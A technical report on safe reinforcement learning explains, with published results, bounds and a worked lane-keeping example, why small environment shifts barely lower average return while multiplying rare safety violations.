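# Rare safety violations and average return when the environment changes slightly

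## Return, violation probability and what counts as a small change

In reinforcement learning, a program called a controller acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When some outcomes are dangerous, engineers add a safety limit and check that the trained controller rarely crosses it. That check applies only to the environment in which they made it, and the controller nearly always runs in a slightly different one because motors wear, sensors drift and simulators are inexact. Its average reward can then barely change while its safety violations become several times more frequent.

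In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated car for driving fast between two boundaries and assigned a cost whenever it crossed a boundary or broke a speed limit. They then slightly falsified the readings on which the trained controller acted. The average reward per episode fell by only a quarter of one per cent, from 560.86 to 559.45, while the average cost rose from 0.16 to 3.7, about 23 times as much. An engineer who watched only the reward would have missed this increase. At risky moments, an attack algorithm searched within a small range for the false reading that would change the car's action most, so a typical sensor error of the same size may do much less.

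### Policies, returns and constraints

A *policy* is the rule the trained controller follows. It takes the current state of the environment, or sensor readings of it, and gives a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and the *expected return* is the average return over episodes. Many papers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that the return stays finite even if the run never ends.

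The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition model that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *constrained MDP* adds a second signal, the cost c, beside the reward r. In one standard benchmark task, for example, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step at which its forward speed exceeds 3.21 metres per second. The problem is then to find the policy π that

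maximises J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes and d is the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call a policy safe exactly when it satisfies this inequality, and most of the field does the same.

Both averages depend on the transition model, so a policy that satisfies the inequality under one model may violate it under another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently broke safety requirements on unseen patients. Most people would not call the metabolic differences between patients slight, so the experiment shows that constraint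 satisfaction need not carry over to a changed environment, but not how much effect a small change has. Kwon and colleagues also remark that earlier studies of changed environments measured mainly reward, which may be why the safety failures went unnoticed for so long.

The *nominal environment* is the one in which the developers trained the policy or checked its safety. The *shifted environment* is the slightly different one in which the policy then runs.

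### Expected cost and the chance of a violation

Chen and Paternain (2024) point out in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected total cost can allow violations in every episode, provided the amount of violation stays under the threshold. They define a policy as (1−δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, the state stays inside the safe set throughout the episode.

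The *violation probability* is the chance of crossing a safety limit, and it means little unless the time unit is given. The per-step probability is the chance of being outside the limit at a given time step, while the per-episode probability is the chance of being outside it at least once during the episode. The two are connected by Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Wachi, Shen and Sui use it in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to show that the per-episode probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the per-episode probability below 1%.

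The reverse does not hold, and the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Take two invented driving policies, with a cost of 1 for every step spent outside the lane:

- The *line-toucher* drifts over the marking in 20% of episodes and is back after one step. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- The *road-leaver* goes wrong in only 0.5% of episodes, but then stays outside for 100 steps. Its expected cost is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.

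With a limit of 0.3 on expected cost, the policy that touches the line passes and the policy that leaves the road fails. With a limit of 1% on the per-episode violation probability, the policy that leaves the road passes and the other fails. Which policy is safer depends on what is outside the lane. Touching the line hardly matters if there is a wide shoulder beyond it, but if there is oncoming traffic, one step over the line may be as bad as a hundred.

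The example also shows how loose Boole's inequality can be. For the line-toucher, the expected number of unsafe steps equals the per-episode violation probability. For the road-leaver, it is a hundred times larger, because the unsafe steps occur together in the same episodes. Chen and Paternain prove that, in training, a strict enough limit on the expected count guarantees (1−δ)-safety, but the best return attainable under that limit is never higher than under the probability constraint itself and may be lower.

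### Changes in the dynamics and changes in what the policy sees

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five components that can change separately: the starting state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the transition and the reward. Two of them matter here.

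A *dynamics shift* changes the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Lower friction, a heavier load, a longer steering delay and stronger gusts are all dynamics shifts, because a car that takes the same action from the same position can end up somewhere else.

An *observation shift* changes what the policy observes but not the true dynamics. If a camera is mounted two centimetres off centre, for example, the road and the car behave as before, but the policy acts on a wrong position, and the error affects the true state through its actions. The falsified readings in the experiment of Liu and colleagues were also an observation shift.

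A policy that tolerates one sort of change may not tolerate the other, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed. They also found that none of the studies they selected for comparison tested an observation shift.

Some practical changes fit neither description. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size it could not observe, and then widened the pillars. The arm and its sensors worked as before, but collisions began further out. Policies whose reward penalised only collisions had learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the surface. When the radius had grown from 30 to 55 millimetres, fewer than 10% of their episodes reached the goal without a collision. That is a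 large change, but smaller ones can also cause collisions, since growth of a centimetre already uses up the clearance. Hao notes that meeting a limit on expected collision cost at the training radius would not guarantee a margin at a larger radius either, though the study did not test methods that impose such a limit.

### How small is small

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The most natural measure is the change in a physical parameter, such as 5% less friction or two centimetres of sensor bias. Theorists more often compare the transition models directly, and the two measures they use most can give completely different results.

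*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. Tangri and Calliess use it to bound how far the expected cost can rise between a simulator and the real system when the two differ only in their transitions and starting states. Errors accumulate over time, and the bound reflects this. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, identical starting states and an average distance of only 0.001 per step, their formula permits the discounted cost to rise by 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. (The inputs are chosen for illustration, and the formula gives a ceiling, not a forecast.)

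*Wasserstein distance* instead measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a method for moving policies from simulators to robots, uses it for a similar bound: the real expected cost is at most the simulated one plus a term proportional to the average distance between simulated and real transitions. Suppose a simulator without randomness places the car one millimetre to the left of where it really goes. The Wasserstein distance is one millimetre, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two models never agree on the next position.

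In this report, a "small" change is a change of a few per cent in a physical parameter or a modest sensor error, whatever its effect on return or violation probability.

### Differences and factors

The return can barely move while violations multiply partly because the change in return is compared with a large number and the change in violation probability with a tiny one. Suppose that a shift lowers the return from 100 to 99 and adds 0.01 to the per-episode violation probability. Each change is one hundredth of its scale, but if the violation probability was 0.0001 before the shift, it is now 0.0101, or 101 times as high.

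Published guarantees usually bound the difference between the violation probabilities before and after a shift. A typical lemma, in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows that if the transitions and the safety cost respond to the environment's parameters at a bounded rate, the violation probability after a shift is at most the old one plus a constant times the size of the shift. An added term of 1 in 1,000 matters little when the old probability is 20%, but when it is 1 in 10,000, the same term allows it to rise to eleven times its old value.

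The *violation factor* is the violation probability in the shifted environment divided by that in the nominal one. It matters to a fleet operator because the expected number of episodes with a violation rises in proportion to it. Over a million episodes, a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increases that number from about 100 to about 500. The factor can mislead on its own, since a tenfold increase from one in a billion may concern nobody. It is undefined when the nominal probability is zero.

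All of these cases occur in the results of Liu and colleagues. The table shows results on their six tasks for policies without any special protection, under the attack described at the start. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and concern expected cost, because Liu and colleagues do not report violation probabilities.

| Task | Average return | Average cost | Cost difference | Cost factor |
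|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 560.86 → 559.45 | 0.16 → 3.70 | +3.54 | 23 |
| Drone, run | 346.10 → 344.95 | 0.00 → 1.76 | +1.76 | undefined |
| Ant, run | 703.11 → 702.31 | 1.30 → 2.53 | +1.23 | 1.9 |
| Car, circle | 446.83 → 406.75 | 1.32 → 21.85 | +20.53 | 17 |
| Drone, circle | 706.94 → 634.54 | 4.55 → 29.04 | +24.49 | 6.4 |
| Ant, circle | 186.71 → 185.15 | 4.47 → 5.26 | +0.79 | 1.2 |

The car on the straight run has the largest factor, and the drone on the circle has the largest difference. The four-legged "ant" on the circle hardly reacts by either measure, so the effect is not universal. In two tasks the return falls by 9 or 10%, enough for an attentive operator to notice. The averages are also rough. The 3.70 in the top row has a standard deviation of 7.65, so the cost is spread very unevenly over the 250 test episodes. Later comparisons give both the factor and the difference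 where the data allow, because neither is enough on its own.

### The lane-keeping vehicle

Readers can rarely trace a probability from cause to effect in experiments, so the sections below use a single worked example. Its numbers were all calculated for this report and are not published results.

A vehicle should stay near the middle of its lane. Let x(t) be its sideways deviation at step t. With the policy at the wheel, the deviation follows

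x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise.

The 0.9 describes the car and policy together, with the steering removing a tenth of the deviation at every step. The noise represents gusts and bumps. It is independent from step to step and normally distributed with mean zero. The unit of x is chosen so that its long-run variance v is 1. Since v = 0.81 v + (variance of the noise), the noise must have a variance of 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.44. In the long run, x has a standard normal distribution. If one unit is 20 centimetres, the car spends about two thirds of its time within 20 centimetres of the middle.

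The return is 100 minus the average of x squared. That average equals the variance, so the nominal return is 99.0.

The safety limit is |x| = 4, which corresponds to 80 centimetres. A standard normal variable falls outside this limit with probability about 0.000063, which is the nominal violation probability per time step. At ten steps a second, this amounts to one step outside the limit every 26 minutes on average. That rate would be unacceptable on a real road, but the example only needs violations to be rare.

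For an episode of 1,000 steps, Boole's inequality gives a violation probability of at most 6.3%. The true value is lower because violations come in runs. A vehicle that is outside the limit is still outside one step later about a third of the time. Counting only the steps at which the vehicle goes outside the limit lowers the bound to 4.2%.

An engineer could write the safety requirement for this vehicle in three ways. A *chance constraint* caps the violation probability at a stated risk level, say 10 in 100,000 per step, which the nominal vehicle meets. A constraint on *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, caps the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it accounts for how far the vehicle strays as well as how often. A *worst-case cost constraint* requires the expected total cost to stay under its limit in every environment in a stated set, such as every noise level up to some maximum.

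## Why a tail probability is multiplied while an average barely moves

Violations hardly show in the expected return because so few episodes contain one. Let p be the per-episode violation probability, G the average return of episodes without a violation and B the average return of episodes with one. Then

expected return = (1 − p) G + p B = G − p (G − B).

If a shift raises p but does not change G or B, the expected return falls by the increase in p times the loss G − B.

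Suppose G is 100 and a violation destroys the whole return, so B is 0. (The numerical examples and tables in this section are calculations for this report unless a source is cited.) If 1 in 1,000 episodes contains a violation, the expected return is 99.9. If 5 in 1,000 do in the shifted environment, it is 99.5. The violation factor is 5, but the expected return is only 0.4% lower. Violations would have to become 51 times as frequent to lower it by 5%.

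In many tasks, a violation takes away much less than the whole return. A warehouse robot that clips a shelf and drives on may earn almost as much reward as usual. B can even exceed G when obeying the limit reduces the reward, as in the car task of Liu and colleagues, which rewarded speed and assigned a cost to speeding. In such tasks, more violations can raise the average return.

A real shift usually changes G too, because it affects ordinary driving. Dilution explains why extra violations barely change the return, but not why a small shift would produce so many of them. That depends on the shape of the tail.

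### The normal tail

In this example, a quantity such as a vehicle's sideways deviation at one time step follows a normal distribution, and a violation occurs whenever it exceeds a limit on one side. The table gives the violation probability per step, in violations per million steps, with the violation factor in brackets. Distances are in nominal standard deviations.

| Limit | Nominal | Mean moves 0.25 towards the limit | Mean moves 0.5 towards the limit | Spread grows by 20% |
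|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,980 (2.2) | 6,210 (4.6) | 6,210 (4.6) |
| 4 | 31.7 | 88.4 (2.8) | 233 (7.3) | 429 (13.5) |
| 5 | 0.287 | 1.02 (3.5) | 3.40 (11.9) | 15.5 (54) |

The factors grow down each column because the normal density falls by a larger factor with each further standard deviation from the mean. It drops by a factor of 33 between 3 and 4 standard deviations and by a factor of 90 between 4 and 5. Moving the mean half a standard deviation toward the limit has the same effect as bringing the limit that much closer, so the same shift multiplies the tail probability by more when the limit is further out.

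Increasing the standard deviation by 20% has the same effect as dividing the distance to the limit by 1.2. A limit 3 standard deviations from the mean is then effectively 2.5 away, one at 4 is 3.33 away, and one at 5 is 4.17 away. At 3 standard deviations, this has the same effect as shifting the mean 0.5 standard deviations toward the limit. For more distant limits, the wider spread raises the tail probability more than that shift does, because it reduces the distance by a fixed proportion rather than a fixed amount.

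As the limit rises, the wider spread multiplies the violation rate by a larger factor but adds fewer violations. At a limit of 3, the factor is 4.6 and the wider spread adds almost 4,900 violations per million steps. At 5, the factor is 54, the largest, but the wider spread adds only 15 violations per million steps.

The same effect appears in weather records. *Working Group I*, the scientific volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment, notes that a modest change in the mean can change the frequency of many extremes by a surprising amount.

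The lane-keeping vehicle's limit is at 4 on either side, and its return is 100 minus the average of x squared. If the spread of x grows by 20%, the variance rises from 1 to 1.44 and the return falls from 99.0 to 98.56, or by 0.4%. The per-step violation probability rises from 63 to 858 per million. At ten steps a second, that means about 31 steps outside the limit per hour, up from two or three. Ordinary driving inside the limit, where the vehicle wanders a little more, accounts for 0.425 of the 0.44 lost from the return, and steps outside the limit account for the other 0.015.

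A change in friction or sensing widens the spread by an amount that depends on feedback over time, which can considerably enlarge the effect of a small physical change.

### Where the likelihood ratio is large

The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability in the shifted environment divided by its probability in the nominal one. When the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifts from 0 to m, the ratio at x is exp(mx − m²/2). For m = 0.5, it is 0.54 at x = −1, 0.88 at 0, 1.46 at 1 and 6.5 at 4.

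The ratio averages exactly 1 over all outcomes, weighted by their nominal probability. An expected return depends on all outcomes, so ratios above and below 1 largely offset each other. The violation factor is the average ratio over the violating outcomes alone. In this example, the ratio is at least 6.5 for all of them and averages 7.3, as shown in the table.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) describe this distinction in general terms in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*. The change in an ordinary average can be bounded by controlling relative entropy, which is the mean of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Bounding the change in a rare event's probability requires controlling all the moments of that logarithm, because a likelihood ratio that is very large on a tiny set of outcomes hardly affects the mean of the logarithm.

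### How fast a rare probability can respond

Few simulated robots produce exactly normal outcomes, but *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) covers general distributions. Let θ be a parameter of the environment, p_θ(x) the density of outcomes and A the rare event. The paper's measure of sensitivity is the derivative of log P(A) with respect to θ. This is the relative rate at which P(A) changes, so if it equals 4, raising θ by 0.01 raises the probability by about 4%.

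The *score* W(x) is the derivative of log p_θ(x), so it is the relative rate at which the density at one particular outcome changes. Since the derivative of p_θ is W times p_θ,

d/dθ log P(A) = (1/P(A)) ∫_A W(x) p_θ(x) dx = E[ W | A ].

The relative sensitivity of a rare event's probability is the average score given that the event happens. Over all outcomes, the score averages zero because the total probability stays at 1.

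If θ is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the score at x is x − θ. Among outcomes beyond a limit at 4, the average x is 4.23, so moving the mean a hundredth of a standard deviation toward the limit raises the violation probability by a little over 4%. If θ is instead the logarithm of the standard deviation, the score is x² − 1 and its average beyond the limit is 16.9. Increasing the standard deviation by 1% then raises the violation probability by about 18%.

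An ordinary average, such as the expected value of a return f, has the derivative E[fW]. A bound of the Cramér–Rao type follows from it:

|d/dθ E[f]| ≤ (standard deviation of f) × √F, where F = E[W²].

F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the whole distribution responds to θ. The bound is useful for returns. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 5 and F is 1, the expected return changes by at most 5 per unit of θ, or at most about 2.5 for half a unit.

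The same inequality fails for rare events. Take f to be 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, and divide by P(A) to obtain the relative rate:

|d/dθ log P(A)| ≤ √((1 − P(A)) / P(A)) × √F.

For the limit at 4, the right-hand side is 178, while the true value is 4.23. Dupuis and colleagues call the bound "rather useless" because it grows like one over the square root of the probability. The bound is this loose because it allows for a score of about 178 everywhere on A and almost zero elsewhere, whereas a normal distribution's score reaches 178 only at 178 standard deviations from the mean.

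Their replacement uses the whole distribution of the score, through the function H(s) = log E[exp(sW)]. The exponential gives rare, large scores a heavy weight. For every event with probability P(A) = exp(−M),

d/dθ log P(A) ≤ inf over s > 0 of (H(s) + M) / s.

Dupuis and colleagues derive this inequality using the Rényi divergences, a family of distances between distributions, but a short argument also gives it. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so exp(s E[W | A]) is at most E[exp(sW) | A]. That is at most E[exp(sW)] / P(A), because leaving out the outcomes outside A can only lower the average in the numerator. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives the bound (H(s) + M)/s, which holds for every positive s, including the one that makes the bound smallest. The bound depends on the event only through M, so a single calculation of H covers every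 event of the same rarity.

For the mean of a normal distribution, W is itself normal with mean zero and variance F, which makes H(s) = s²F/2. The expression to minimise is then sF/2 + M/s. Its minimum lies at s = √(2M/F), and its value there is

√(2MF).

The paper's normal example has 2M + 1 under the root, but solving the paper's condition gives 2M. For the limit at 4, M is 10.4 and F is 1, so the bound is 4.55, only slightly above the true value of 4.23.

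The two usable bounds share the factor √F:

- An ordinary average changes by at most √F times its own standard deviation per unit of θ.
- The logarithm of a rare probability rises by at most √F times √(2M) per unit of θ.

The number √(2M) grows slowly with rarity, from 3.7 for an event of 1 in 1,000 to 5.3 for one in a million. The tail probability changes much more than the average because this number limits a logarithm. Adding 2 to the natural logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by 7.4, whereas a return that moves by half of its standard deviation may change by only 2 or 3%.

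Derivatives describe very small changes. For a change of any size, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, prove that for any k > 1

log Q(A) ≤ (1 − 1/k) log P(A) + (k − 1) R_k.

Here P and Q are the nominal and shifted distributions, and R_k is the Rényi divergence of order k, which gives large likelihood ratios more weight as k grows. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts by m, R_k equals m²/2 for every k. The k that gives the tightest bound limits the violation factor to at most exp(m√(2M) − m²/2). For a shift of 0.5 and a limit at 4, this bound is 8.6, while the true factor is 7.3.

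### Additive bounds

Total variation distance gives the same additive bound on the change in probability of every event, common or rare. Atar and colleagues remark that relative error is usually what matters for rare events, and an additive bound does not control it.

Two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart have a total variation distance of 0.197. An additive bound therefore allows the probability of exceeding 4 to rise from 0.00003 to 0.197. The actual probability after the shift is 0.00023, and the Rényi bound gives 0.00027.

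The lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* is also additive, so it allows a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 to rise a hundredfold when the added term is 0.01. The paper only sketches a proof of the lemma. It also asserts that a policy may become unsafe before its long-run performance visibly declines, but its experiments do not settle this because they report violations without a complete analysis of task returns.

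A small change in the environment can actually produce a hundredfold rise in the violation probability. Suppose an intermittent fault throws the vehicle outside its limit in an extra 1% of episodes and changes nothing else. The total variation distance between the old and new episodes is 0.01, so the expected value of a return between 0 and 100 cannot change by more than 1. But a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 101 times as large.

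Relative entropy would not reveal the danger either. If the fault changes only how often violations occur, its relative entropy is 0.037, compared with 0.125 for a normal distribution that shifts by half a standard deviation. Yet the normal shift multiplies the probability of an equally rare event by only 6.4, less than the fault does. An additive bound cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to allow for the worse one.

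### When the return falls too

Theory does not promise a stable return any more than a stable violation probability. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the change in expected return after a dynamics shift by

(2γ / (1 − γ)) × (largest total variation distance) × (value range).

The distance is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the nominal and shifted distributions of the next state. The value range is the expected return from the best state minus that from the worst. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198, so a distance of 0.01 per step allows the return to change by almost twice the value range, and the bound is too loose to be reassuring.

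A sharper analysis helps less than one might hope. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound overstates how errors in the transition probabilities accumulate, to the point of exceeding the largest possible return when γ is close to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, and transitions that differ by a total variation distance τ per step, they prove that the discounted return changes by at most

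1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ)).

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this allows a loss of about 50 out of 100, where the standard bound allows 99. They also prove, with a two-state example, that no better bound of this kind exists. The first state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second gives nothing. In the nominal model, the system never leaves the first state, so its return is 100. In the shifted model, it moves to the second state with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays there, so its expected return is about 50.

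*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that if the bound is already tight, better guarantees must come from training the simulator with a different objective.

The example also shows a limit of the dilution argument. An event with probability 0.01 per step happens within a hundred steps in 63% of runs. When an event is this common per episode, the formula with G and B predicts a large fall in return, even though the event is rare at any single step.

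In practice, average returns do decline. Ying and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots with five algorithms, ten policies for each, and then changed the robots' mass. Returns declined more the further the mass moved from its training value. Two algorithms held steady, but they had learned little to begin with. On the two-legged walker, one of them had reached a return of 629, against 2,946 for PPO, a standard algorithm. Ying and colleagues attribute this steadiness to a narrow value range, since a policy that gets little reward from every state cannot lose much. In the walker and hopper tasks, the episode also ends when the robot falls, so each extra fall loses all the reward that would have followed.

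Designers can deliberately make the return depend on violations. If the policy with a normal return of 100 loses 10,000 for each violation, a rise from 1 to 5 violations per 1,000 episodes lowers the expected return from 90 to 50. So whether the average stays steady depends on how much reward each violation removes as well as how often violations happen.

### Common events and shifts away from the limit

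The probability of a common event cannot grow by a large factor. A probability of 20% can at most become five times as large, and usually the increase is far smaller. With a limit at 1 standard deviation, shifting the mean by 0.5 standard deviations raises the violation probability from 16% to 31%, a factor of 1.9, compared with 7.3 for a limit at 4 standard deviations. The bound √(2MF) reflects this, because M approaches zero as the event becomes certain.

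If the mean instead moves 0.5 away from a limit at 4, the violation probability falls to about a ninth of its old value. A small change in a parameter has almost no effect on the probability if the score averages zero over the violating outcomes.

The lane-keeping vehicle has a limit on each side. A constant offset of 0.1 makes violations 52% more frequent on the side the vehicle shifts toward and 35% less frequent on the other, so the total rises by only 9%. With an offset of 0.5, nearly all violations are on the near side, and the total is 3.7 times the nominal one, which is half the factor for a vehicle with only that limit. A wider spread raises the probability on both sides, so neither side compensates for the other.

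### Heavy tails

The normal distribution has a light tail, in which probability falls faster than exponentially. Some quantities have power-law tails instead. In the simplest case, the probability of exceeding a limit ℓ is (c/ℓ)^a, where c sets the scale and a is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail.

If the scale grows by 20%, the probability of a violation is multiplied by 1.2^a regardless of the limit, or about 1.7 for a = 3. A change in the tail index a can multiply the probability by a factor that grows without bound as the limit rises. The table compares these factors for events that are equally rare in the nominal environment.

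| Nominal probability | Normal tail, spread grows by 20% | Power law with index 3, scale grows by 20% | Power law, index falls from 3 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 in a million | 37 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 290 | 1.7 | 32 |

At equal nominal probability, the light-tailed system is much more sensitive to a change of scale because its tail probability falls faster with distance. Under the normal distribution, moving the limit from 4 to 5 standard deviations makes exceeding it about a hundred times rarer. Under a power law of index 3, the limit has to be 4.6 times as far away to get the same reduction. With a light tail, a small increase in the distance to the limit therefore makes violations much rarer, but a shift that removes that small distance also removes the gain.

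Dupuis and colleagues mention that an event's probability can grow by a factor of at most the largest likelihood ratio. The constant factor in the middle column follows from this bound. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.7 when only the scale of the power law changes, but it grows without limit along the tail when the index falls.

Ordinary data may not show which case applies. Birrell and colleagues study very early failures of lithium-ion batteries using 124 recorded failure times. Their fitted model follows a power law near time zero, but hardly any of the recorded failures lie there, so the data barely constrain its exponent. Several classical bounds require a bounded likelihood ratio, which means that the true tail must decay at least as fast as the fitted one. For the batteries, this would rule out a tail heavier than the model's, which is the case an engineer needs to examine. Birrell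 and colleagues instead let the analyst specify how heavy the tail of the likelihood ratio may be, and derive from this an upper bound on the probability of failure.

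## How changes in dynamics and observations reach the safety limit

The examples so far began with a distribution that had already shifted, but a real change begins with a physical fault, such as tyres that lose grip, a camera that slips in its mount or a computer that responds late. The control loop then turns the fault into a new distribution of states. We can work out every stage by hand for the lane-keeping vehicle. All numbers in this section without a source were calculated for this report.

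### Three small changes to the vehicle

The nominal vehicle follows x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise, and each of the following changes alters one part of this loop.

**Weaker feedback.** Suppose that on a slippery road the same steering removes only 8% of the deviation, so the coefficient rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The long-run variance v then satisfies v = 0.92² v + 0.19, so

v = 0.19 / (1 − 0.8464) = 1.237.

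The coefficient has grown by about 2%, which raises the variance by 24% because each gust now takes longer to die away and more gusts overlap. The standard deviation is now 1.112, so the limit is at 4 / 1.112 = 3.60 standard deviations instead of 4. The vehicle is outside the limit in 323 steps per million, up from 63.

**Stronger noise.** If the standard deviation of the gusts rises by 10%, so does the standard deviation of x. The variance of x is then 1.21, the limit lies at 4 / 1.1 = 3.64 standard deviations, and the vehicle is outside it in 277 steps per million.

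Suppose a biased sensor always reports the vehicle's position half a unit, or 10 centimetres, too far to the right. The policy corrects a tenth of this false deviation at every step, which pushes the vehicle 0.05 units to the left. The vehicle drifts left until the normal correction balances this push, which happens half a unit off centre (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). Its position then averages half a unit left of centre, with the same spread as before. The earlier calculation for an offset of this size gave 3.7 times the nominal violation probability, or 236 steps outside the limit per million.

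| Change | Average of x² | Return, 100 − average of x² | Return, 100 − 50 × average of x² | Steps outside per million | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 99.00 | 50.0 | 63 | – |
| Feedback 0.90 → 0.92 | 1.24 | 98.76 | 38.2 | 323 | 5.1 |
| Noise 10% larger | 1.21 | 98.79 | 39.5 | 277 | 4.4 |
| Sensor bias of 0.5 | 1.25 | 98.75 | 37.5 | 236 | 3.7 |

Of the three faults, the sensor bias lowers the return most but increases violations least, so ranking them by lost return would put the least dangerous one first.

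The return in the third column hardly changes because almost all of it is a fixed 100 points that the vehicle collects wherever it is in the lane. In the fourth column, the tracking penalty is weighted 50 times as heavily, and the same three changes lower the return by 21 to 25%, a noticeable drop. A robot rewarded for staying close to a path resembles this second case, while one rewarded for distance covered or parcels delivered is closer to the first. But even the tracking penalty alone grows by only about a quarter, while violations become four or five times as frequent.

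### How noise carries a system out of its safe region

The lane-keeping vehicle is linear and its noise is normally distributed, so its tail has a simple formula. Most systems have no such formula, but around 1970 the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a theory of how often weak noise drives a system out of a region to which it would otherwise return.

Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the main result from the probability of a single path. At every moment, noise must supply the difference between the system's actual velocity and the velocity it would have without noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of a path falls exponentially with the squared difference, totaled along the path and divided by the noise strength ε. Among paths that leave the region, the one with the smallest total is by far the most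 likely, and that total is called the *barrier*. The average exit time then grows like exp(barrier/ε), so the exit rate scales like exp(−barrier/ε).

*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) outlines a proof that treats an exit as the result of repeated trials. Wherever the system starts, it soon returns near its resting point, and it then has the same tiny chance of exiting in each stretch of time. The number of stretches until it exits is therefore roughly geometric, with an average of one over that chance.

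Suppose the barrier is 9 times the noise strength and the noise variance rises by 25%. The ratio of barrier to noise strength falls to 9 / 1.25 = 7.2, which multiplies the exit rate by exp(9 − 7.2) = exp(1.8), or about 6. If the ratio started at 3, the same increase in noise would multiply the rate by exp(0.6), or about 1.8.

Yan shows that when a system is pulled back in proportion to its deviation, the barrier up to a deviation x is x²/2. In the lane-keeping vehicle's units, ε is 1 and the safety limit is at x = 4, so the barrier at the limit is 8. The resulting exponential factor, e⁻⁸, is also the dominant factor in the normal tail.

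These results hold in the limit of small noise, where the barrier is many times the noise strength. They give the exponent but not the factor that multiplies the exponential, and Yan notes that at moderate noise this factor is usually the main source of disagreement with experiments. Kramers' law, a formula from the study of chemical reactions, gives the factor for a particle that crosses a hilltop between two valleys. In one dimension the factor depends only on the curvature at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the hill, so extra noise does not change it. The pull towards the middle of a lane keeps growing beyond the lane boundary, so the boundary is not a hilltop. Its factor falls as the noise grows, which reduces the sixfold increase above to about 5.4-fold.

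When noise comes in discrete jumps, as in chemical reactions between individual molecules, a normal approximation underestimates the probability of fast excursions. In Yan's analysis, this error is in the exponent of the probability.

An engineer cannot infer the barrier from how well the system handles small disturbances. Yan describes a simulated ecosystem with two stable states. It recovers from small disturbances about twice as fast in one state as in the other, but it spent over 64% of its time near the slower one. The noise in this simulation was too strong for the small-noise formulas to apply exactly. Average tracking error mostly reflects small disturbances, so it has the same weakness as a measure of safety.

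### Weaker recovery near the limit

A fault can lower the barrier without affecting ordinary driving. Suppose a weak steering motor can correct at most 0.25 units, or 5 centimetres, per step. The policy commands a correction of a tenth of the deviation, so the motor limits the correction only when the vehicle is more than 2.5 units from the middle. The nominal vehicle spends 1.2% of its time beyond that distance.

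The effect is easiest to calculate in continuous time, where the density of x is proportional to exp(−U(x)) and U(x) is the barrier up to x. Up to 2.5, U is x²/2 as before. Beyond that the pull towards the middle stays constant, so U rises along a straight line:

U(4) = 2.5²/2 + 2.5 × (4 − 2.5) = 6.875, instead of 8.

The density at the limit is therefore about exp(1.125) = 3.1 times as high. It also falls more slowly beyond the limit, because a vehicle there takes longer to return. Together, these effects raise the share of time spent outside the limit from 63 to 329 per million, a factor of 5.2. The average of x² rises by less than 2%, and the return falls from 99.00 to 98.98. Even with the 50-fold tracking penalty, the return would fall only from 50.0 to 49.1.

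Violations increase as much as they did with the weaker feedback, but return falls by less than a tenth as much. Low friction, a heavy load and a worn brake can all have this effect, because they limit the strongest corrections without affecting gentle ones.

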